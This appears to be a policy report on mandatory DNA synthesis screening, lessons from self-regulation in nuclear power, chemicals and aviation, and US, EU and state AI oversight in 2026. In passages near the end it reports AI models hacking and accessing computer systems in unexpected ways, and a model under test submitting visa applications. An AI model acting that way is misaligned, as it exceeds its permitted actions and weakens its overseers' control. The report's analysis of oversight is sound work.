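In early June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft AI signed an open letter with scientists, former security officials, the chair of the IGSC's board and the chief executives of two synthesis companies, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. Alex Tabarrok, an economist who thinks the FDA is too strict with new drugs, also signed, which suggests that support went well beyond people who usually favour regulation.

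The letter, in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), calls on legislators to make screening mandatory for orders of synthetic DNA and RNA and for the machines that make them. (FAI is the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter.) Suppliers would have to look for dangerous sequences, check that customers are legitimate, and keep records so that investigators could trace an order. The signatories wanted Congress to act during its current session, and suggested that states consider requirements based on existing guidelines, to avoid conflicting laws. Some coverage made the letter sound like a broader request for rules on AI. Semafor reported that the AI chiefs had called for laws to prevent the use of AI to create biological weapons, and the headline of Euronews' *Tech giants warn AI safety gaps could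 hand bioweapons to bad actors* (2026) gave a similar impression.

The letter cites AI as a reason for urgency, because better models may remove some of the knowledge barriers that have held attackers back. But it calls the evidence about AI's present effect on biological risk "genuinely mixed" and says the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. It doesn't ask for restrictions on AI models.

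### The bills in Congress

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill in January 2026 that would do much of what the letter asks. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* adds that the bill would cover every company selling to American customers and set up audits and adversarial tests.

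Panjabi (2026) complained in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that the Senate bill had not moved by October. Members of both parties introduced a House bill on the same subject at the end of August, and it went to committee. In mid-November, NTI urged Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027. A separate, milder House bill would support only voluntary standards. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes this approach as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation".

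An American law could have considerable influence on foreign DNA suppliers, who would have to comply or give up their largest market. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and they think a rule for everyone who sells to them might reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Congress therefore has more power over a foreign DNA company than over the maker of a free open-weight model, who may have no American sales to lose.

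The European Union may be the first to require screening by law. Its proposed Biotech Act would cover all suppliers in its market, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. Britain has only voluntary guidance.

### Why would companies ask for a mandate?

Blue Heron and other companies probably screened orders partly out of conscience, since they paid for screening when few people outside the field would have noticed if they hadn't. A conscientious supplier also has reason to want its competitors held to the same rule.

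The companies' desire to stop rivals from undercutting them explains their request for a mandate at least as well. The companies that signed already pay for screening, so a mandate would add little to their costs but a lot to those of rivals that don't screen. The White House policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. All suppliers also stand to lose if somebody uses synthetic DNA in an attack, and a common legal standard might protect careful companies from lawsuits.

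A less flattering explanation is that established companies want to keep newcomers out. Mehta and Hopkins warn of this because large firms can more easily afford to comply with regulation. One signatory, Kevin Flyangolts, runs Aclid, which sells screening services and would gain customers from a mandate. But young companies such as Ansa signed too, and free software keeps the basic cost of screening down. The letter also asks for measures that many suppliers already take, whereas a company trying to shut out competitors would presumably prefer something more expensive. The danger of newcomers being shut out may come later, when experts from the big suppliers advise officials on detailed rules for audits and certification.

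In 2021 a Maryland bill would have fined suppliers up to $1,000 a day for operating without state certification. A local technology industry group opposed it, arguing for federal regulation instead, and the sponsors withdrew it. Five years later there is still no federal law, so an industry's general support for regulation may not mean much until there is a specific bill to support.

Some people doubt that a screening mandate is worthwhile. Epstein and colleagues describe a school of thought that regards screening as largely for show, because universities and funders already supervise the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University argued in 2010 that the government should resist calls for oversight stricter than its voluntary guidance, but by 2021 she was testifying in favour of the Maryland bill. She still considers screening one tool among many, and wants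 more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

### Rules for somebody else's industry

The AI companies that signed the letter were asking Congress to regulate other firms. Synthesis companies would do the screening and pay for it, while AI developers would benefit if screening stopped an attacker whom one of their models had helped. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observed in *Fortune* that the chief executives wanted safeguards against a threat their own technology had helped to create. A sceptic could add that a company under pressure to restrict its models has an obvious interest in directing attention to synthesis companies.

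There are good answers to this. Screening DNA orders works whichever AI model an attacker used, even an open-weight one. The signatories disagreed about AI policy and probably couldn't have agreed on a letter about it. Some of the AI companies, including Anthropic, have separately supported laws regulating their own industry.

Still, the letter's reasoning could also apply to AI. It says that many of the largest and most responsible DNA suppliers already screen voluntarily, and concludes that the law should require all suppliers to do so. Similarly, some AI developers guard their models against biological misuse while others release models with few safeguards. The best reason for treating the two industries differently is that compliance is easier to test in DNA synthesis. An inspector can find out whether a supplier would fill an order it should refuse, and officials have at least a working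 list of sequences to look for, whereas there is not yet an agreed limit to test AI models against.

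## What do nuclear power, chemicals and aviation show about self-regulation?

An industry body can write sensible rules but have no way to make firms follow them, as happened in DNA synthesis. American nuclear utilities created a body that could make its members comply, while the chemical industry's programme lacked that power for many years. Public oversight can also fail, as it did in aviation when a regulator with full legal powers let a dangerous aircraft fly.

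### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, after a panel appointed by President Carter called for reform, nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they fund. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities spends around two weeks at each plant, watching operators work and questioning managers. The institute then scores the plant from 1 (the best) to 4 (significant problems). It doesn't publish the scores, but the utilities' chief executives learn them at a yearly meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the other executives whose businesses that plant endangers. The utilities' mutual insurer requires membership of the institute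 and considers the scores when it sets premiums, so a bad score also costs money.

Keeping the scores secret makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes to a visiting engineer, but it also prevents people living near a plant from finding out its score.

The standard account is Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, based on well over 100 interviews. It describes appalling safety practices before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and gives the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) much of the credit for the improvement afterwards. INPO's own leaders said much the same in 2010 to the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The claim is hard to test because every utility joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison, and because the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory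 Commission (NRC), also imposed many new requirements after 1979.

The institute also had unusual advantages. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), drawing on Rees's work, points out that few companies were involved and that government regulation limited competition between them. Most utilities at the time were local monopolies with state-controlled prices, so a utility that spent more on safety didn't lose customers to one that spent less. An accident at one plant would also have hurt the other utilities. Another meltdown could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, and federal law makes all operators contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance.

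The third advantage was the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that when the Deepwater Horizon commission considered a similar institute for oil companies, co-chairman Bill Reilly said it would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

### Peach Bottom

The institute identified problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania but couldn't by itself get the owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, to fix them. In December 1984 it found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the plant and described the problems as longstanding, according to the *Peach Bottom chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. The following year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. The institute kept pressing the company in private, without success. In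 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators were regularly sleeping on duty.

The institute had much more influence once the plant was closed and losing money. In January 1988 it told the company that its corporate culture had to change, and the two most senior executives left that year. The plant did not restart until 1989.

The private inspectors had recognised the decline more than two years before the regulator acted, which supports the argument that people in an industry know it best. But they couldn't close the plant, and a company willing to put up with its peers' disapproval could carry on. The institute's greatest power may have been that it could tell the regulator what it knew. By 2000 it had done this twice, according to King and Lenox, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown after its own inspection.

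### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little on its own to repair its reputation.

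In 1989 the chemical industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its codes covered more than 100 management practices, but each firm set its own targets. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a factory or, in principle, by using less office paper. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment that nobody outside the firm had to check. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association wasn't entirely free to be stricter, because competition law often restricts how far firms can punish one another.

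King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using government records of toxic releases from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of its size and type. Firms that joined were dirtier than others to begin with and improved no faster than firms that stayed out. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. The study therefore offers only weak evidence that the programme did harm, and even less that it did any good.

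The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at the same pace. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have directed critics' attention towards firms outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier.

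Their main explanation is that membership worked as a "smoke screen". If outsiders can't tell which members have good practices, a firm with poor ones can join for the reputation and has little reason to improve. AI safety frameworks could have a similar effect.

### Fewer accidents but more pollution

Two later studies used better methods to account for firms choosing whether to join. The first, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), examined 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. To account for this choice, it used factors that influenced joining but shouldn't directly affect a plant's pollution, such as whether the plant's owner had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. It estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the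 programme. Since the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, this was equivalent to losing about four years of progress.

The second study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found a much more favourable result on accidents. It covered 2,963 plants and 1,867 firms over the same years, and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. It counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. To separate the programme's effect from differences between the firms that joined and those that didn't, the study used air pollution rules. Firms that already had to cut certain pollutants under these rules gave up little by joining, and the rules themselves shouldn't have affected accidents.

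The size of this effect is doubtful. A different method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. According to the slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the larger estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the programme had no clear effect on fatal accidents. Members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12, so the large benefit depends on the model's estimate that members would have had 4.31 without the programme.

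The model also estimated that, per 100 plants, the programme prevented 5.75 accidents of the kinds most closely related to its codes. This is more than the model's estimate for all accidents, which is implausible unless the programme caused accidents of other kinds. Responsible Care may well have made plants safer, but the 69 per cent figure is too uncertain to rely on.

Still, it makes sense that the programme might have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion injures a company's own workers, wrecks its plant and raises its insurance costs. Closer attention from managers can prevent some explosions fairly cheaply. Reducing pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that self-regulation works best as a complement to public rules.

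If that explanation is right, it doesn't bode well for voluntary limits on biological misuse, whose victims would also be mostly strangers.

### Does a badge with an audit work better?

In 2005 Responsible Care began requiring every member to get certified by an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) studied 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms between 1996 and 2010. It found no statistically significant effect on accidents, even though certification should have made it harder for poor performers to hide. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect. It is also possible that the certifiers checked whether a firm had the right procedures and learned little about how safe its plants were.

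Member firms did benefit in other ways. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, found that an accident at one company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its programme. Li and Khanna's *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (2018) found that members received fewer planned government inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Officials apparently treated membership as a sign of good conduct. That would be a sensible use of limited staff if members polluted less, but the pollution studies give little reason to think they do.

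### Chemicals that terrorists might steal

The theft of dangerous chemicals is a closer parallel to AI misuse than nuclear accidents or factory pollution, which are not deliberate attacks. The United States regulated security against such theft from 2007 to 2023 under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). The end of the programme was close to an experiment in leaving security to companies, but nobody has properly measured the results.

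CFATS covered more than 300 chemicals that terrorists might release, steal or sabotage. About 45,000 facilities handled hazardous chemicals, and officials classed about 3,200 of them as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Each high-risk facility had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, access to restricted areas and computer security. Firms chose their own measures to meet the standards, but inspectors visited every two years and could order corrections.

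Congress let the legal authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme expire in July 2023. The House of Representatives had passed a two-year extension by 409 votes to 1, but the bill stalled in the Senate after an objection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul argued that the programme burdened businesses, kept newcomers out and duplicated other rules. A 2021 Government Accountability Office review gave some support to the last point, finding duplicate requirements in six of eight other federal chemical security programmes. A later attempt to revive CFATS through the annual defence bill never reached the House floor, HSToday reported.

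Since CFATS lapsed, companies no longer have to keep their fences and guards, though they may choose to. *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023) reports that in the months before the lapse, inspectors were making about 160 visits a month and finding security gaps in more than a third of them. Murray ran chemical security at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which administered CFATS, and wanted Congress to restore the programme. Even so, the figure is striking, because these firms had known for years that inspectors would come. Now that they no longer expect visits, they probably have at least as many gaps.

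Little is known about what has happened since. GAO reported in September 2026 that CISA had not assessed the effects of the lapse and no longer kept its old inspection data in a form that auditors could readily use. CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in a year, and it now makes few of the voluntary site visits that were supposed to fill some of the gap. When a government stops inspecting an industry, it also loses information it needs to judge whether stopping was a mistake. The absence of a terrorist attack since the lapse would prove little, because such attacks were already rare.

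The industry itself wants the rules back. In a January 2024 survey of 79 firms for the American Chemistry Council's *National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism* (2024), 96 per cent supported renewing CFATS. As in DNA synthesis, the firms had mixed motives, and many worried that states would pass conflicting rules instead. They also expected to consider changing their security measures and spending if the lapse continued and left them to regulate themselves.

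Firms particularly missed using CFATS to check workers and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, which private companies can't search themselves. More than half of the firms surveyed had no adequate alternative. The programme was vetting about 500,000 people when it ended, and over its lifetime it identified 13 who were on the list. That is a tiny share, and being on the list doesn't prove that someone was planning an attack. But the checks cost the government only about $500,000 a year, or very roughly $300,000 for each match.

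GAO recommended letting firms use the watchlist voluntarily, but the Department of Homeland Security refused, citing privacy and legal problems. AI developers that vet biologists for trusted access also can't use it, even if they want to be thorough.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Public oversight can fail under competitive pressure too. In 2011 American Airlines, a longtime loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy hundreds of jets from Airbus, including a new fuel-efficient version of the A320. Developing a new aircraft would have taken Boeing much longer than updating an old one, so within weeks it responded by announcing the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design.

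The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. Anything that drew attention to MCAS therefore threatened this selling point.

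The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the aircraft, but the law let it delegate much of the work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. The practice is old and sensible, because the FAA could never hire enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. But Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents reported possible undue pressure. Meanwhile, Congress had been urging the FAA to delegate more because it was worried about American manufacturers' competitiveness.

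Late in development, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training didn't know this and agreed to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement of a criminal fraud charge, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA was among the last major regulators to do so.

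Few companies have better reasons to be careful than Boeing had, yet its managers seem to have misjudged the danger while concentrating on a rival. Most of the victims were passengers of Boeing's own customers, investigators could trace the crashes to a particular system, and the disaster cost Boeing more than $20 billion. On each of these points, AI developers have weaker reasons to prevent biological misuse. A defender of self-regulation could say with some truth that the FAA's approval gave airlines and passengers false confidence, but the FAA failed mainly where it had delegated its judgment to Boeing.

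The FAA's wider record is much better than this case suggests. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on an American passenger airline killed more than one person on board. After the crashes, the FAA and Congress used powers that no private body has. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, and Congress tightened the rules on delegation.

A new AI regulator might depend on developers even more than the FAA depended on Boeing. Aviation officials had decades of experience with aircraft and agreed on what made one safe. An AI regulator would start without that experience or an agreed standard of safety, and politicians who fear losing a race with China might press it to trust the companies' own tests.

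### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King, who studied Responsible Care, identifies some common features of programmes that work. They use outside pressure to discipline members, often have third parties check compliance, and provide a way to revise the rules. The nuclear case suggests that the number of firms and a shared reputation also matter.

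| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical makers before 2005 | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | A few dozen, with little competition | Up to 160 members among about 1,500 firms | A handful in the lead, in fierce competition, with others close behind |
| Firms can observe one another | Yes, by inspection | Hardly | Only from outside |
| Power to expel or penalise | Some, through insurance and the regulator | On paper | Almost none |
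| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong | Uncertain |
| Credible public threat | Strong | Weak for pollution that the law allowed | Real but unpredictable |

The small number of leading firms is the feature of frontier AI that most favors self-regulation. Each is large enough to gain something from protecting the whole industry's reputation. But they compete for the same customers, unlike the nuclear utilities, and a club of the most careful developers would leave out those whose models attackers are most likely to use.

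In one respect, AI developers can observe each other more easily than reactor operators can. A developer can open an account with a rival and see what its model refuses, but not how well the rival guards its weights, whether it reads its monitoring alerts, or what it found in tests of an unreleased model. Nuclear utilities could send engineers into each other's control rooms because they had few commercial secrets to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic have many, so independent auditors would probably have to inspect them instead. Reactors also have minor faults that inspectors can count, while an AI developer may have no visible failures for years and then a catastrophic one.

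The AI industry has almost no power to penalise its own members. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could expel a company, but the company would lose little because its customers don't need it to be a member. The nuclear institute's scores mattered partly because they affected the price of insurance, and no insurer has similar influence over the large AI developers. Competition law could also be an obstacle, as it was in chemicals, if developers agreed to punish a rival or to delay their products together.

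Whether AI companies share a reputation is harder to judge. The public might blame all of them for an epidemic, as it blamed the whole chemical industry after Bhopal, but only if investigators could trace the epidemic to an AI model. A shared reputation can also lead an industry to improve its image instead of reducing the danger. King and Lenox note that people who overfish suffer when the fish run out, whereas a polluting chemical firm suffers only if the public notices. AI developers are more like the chemical firm, because misuse of their models would hurt them mainly if the public linked it to them.

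AI developers do face some threat of government action. In June 2026, a US government order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days, a step as drastic as closing a reactor. But the government kept its reasons secret, so other developers couldn't learn how to avoid the same treatment. In nuclear power, by contrast, the NRC had written rules and inspectors stationed at the plants, and a utility that received a bad score from its peers knew roughly what would follow if it did nothing.

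The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had existed for four years when US utilities founded their own oversight body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. AI developers who want to copy the nuclear model would be starting without a comparable public regulator.

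## What does public oversight of AI developers require today?

AI developers have some legal duties but no regulator like the one that inspects nuclear plants. California and the European Union have laws in force for the most capable models, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The state laws mostly require a company to publish its own precautions and follow them, while the European law also requires it to reduce the danger. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary agreements, including an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

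### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The definition includes expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon.

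The law excludes information that people could find in a substantially similar form without an AI model. Much of the help that models give novices may come from finding and summarizing published papers, and a developer could argue that the law doesn't cover this help. That argument would be weaker for a model that works out why a particular experiment has failed.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they set capability thresholds, choose safeguards, protect their models' weights and use outside testers. The law doesn't set a threshold or prescribe any safeguard, but a company must comply with its own framework, and the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. A company's commitments are therefore legally binding while they remain in its framework. The company can change the framework if it publishes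 the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a rewrite like Anthropic's of February 2026 would be lawful on those terms.

The fines are small for companies of this size. In the earlier example of two firms, safeguards cost $50 million a year, so a firm that cared only about the penalty would rather pay several fines than pay for the safeguards. Bad publicity from a lawsuit might worry the firm more than the fines.

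SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model and to disclose how far outsiders were involved, though they don't have to involve any. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they may redact trade secrets and security details. The law gives no official the power to inspect a developer or test its models, and the state relies partly on whistleblowers to find out when a company is breaking the rules. Employees who work on catastrophic risks can go to the Attorney General or federal authorities, and the company may not punish them for it.

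Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. For biological misuse, this duty mostly begins after somebody is hurt. If a thief copies a model's weights, for example, the company must report it only if the theft results in death or injury. The five cases of worrying biological research that Anthropic disclosed in September would probably not have qualified as critical safety incidents.

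Developers with less revenue must also report incidents, but they only have to publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that it might then need to pass another law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53 and also covers biological weapons. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

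New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with duties closer to California's.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so. In the chemical industry, third-party certification had no measurable effect on accidents, so the value of these audits will depend largely on whether auditors examine the safeguards themselves or only the paperwork.

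### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, developers of these models must test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers of open-weight models above the threshold must also comply. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

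The EU's AI Act doesn't list the safeguards that a model needs, but developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories must assess four kinds of risk, including the risk that a model will help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and promises not to go ahead with a model that fails them. It also sends its framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, and normally has to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

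The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models itself. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could face a fine of $1.5 billion, enough to change a decision about safeguards.

### Voluntary tests and attempts to override the states

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) suggests he was reacting to the models' hacking abilities. The order gives the government up to 30 days to examine a model, but its provisions centre on cybersecurity.

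The White House met leading AI companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. It kept the resulting rulebook private, which displeased smaller developers, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the rulebook includes anything on biology.

The Trump administration has also tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a bill of a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI rules, and an attempt to add the moratorium to a defence bill also failed (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). Trump then issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and called for a federal framework to replace state laws that conflict with his policy. The White House (2026) has proposed a national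 framework, but it can't displace state laws unless Congress enacts it. Under its own terms, SB 53 gives way to conflicting federal law. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover companies' risk management and independent evaluation.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk (NDTV Profit, 2026). The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

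The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep them from hacking.
- An internal team to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
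- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the teams and auditors and make sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise competition concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

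The accord lists biosecurity only as one of the areas to monitor. It doesn't mention vetting users or blocking dangerous answers, and it sets no minimum level of protection. The auditor has the narrow task of checking whether safeguards work as intended, but a safeguard can do that and still be too weak to stop an attacker.

The accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also doesn't define independence, so a firm could in principle audit controls it had helped to design. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the accord does lack this definition.

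Trump called for "tremendous self-regulation" and described the accord as "morally binding", comparing it to a constitution. House Speaker Mike Johnson called the accord a statement of principles and voluntary commitments.

### Is the accord worth anything?

The most specific criticism, in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, comes from an official who used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a commitment. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet.

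Other critics object to self-regulation more generally. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, called large technology companies' record of self-regulation "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the accord "a recipe for disaster".

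Some companies had asked for more than the accord they signed contains. Amodei had called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI had dropped its opposition to safety bills in California. *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article, argues that the accord still suits the signatories. They already have the four layers, it argues, while smaller rivals would have to build them if Congress made them compulsory. The text does concede that making the steps law may make sense over time.

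The accord also has defenders. Zuckerberg called it a significant positive step that the leaders of every major American AI laboratory had committed to audits and reviews. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a good start towards a standard for self-regulation, though it leaves other questions unanswered.

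Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies that signed the accord already followed several of its practices. But in mid-2025 xAI had published nothing on whether it tested its models for biological risk, so regular outside audits might change more there than at Anthropic. The accord could therefore do some good by raising standards at the least open signatories, but it doesn't apply to companies that didn't sign.

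### Have the companies complied?

It is too early to tell, because the accord had no deadlines until December. The companies agreed to some dates on 3 December, at a meeting with members of a federal AI task force that Trump had set up in October. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance. All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

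These commitments are more specific than the accord, since anyone can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. They are still vague on biology. According to the White House statement, quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the controls will monitor models' alignment in areas "including cybersecurity and biosecurity". Their stated purpose is to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. This is a sensible response to the year's hacking incidents, but it does little about deliberate misuse.

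The task force took its first "action" in October after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force is also considering whether existing liability laws could hold AI companies accountable. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of February 2027.

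### Could the FTC enforce a broken promise?

A voluntary promise may still have legal consequences, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers. At the end of September, the FTC disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, prompted by the hacking incidents. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the agency to demand documents and testimony from executives. In *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, Brinsa (2026) argues that the investigation could turn voluntary safety statements into evidence against the companies that made them.

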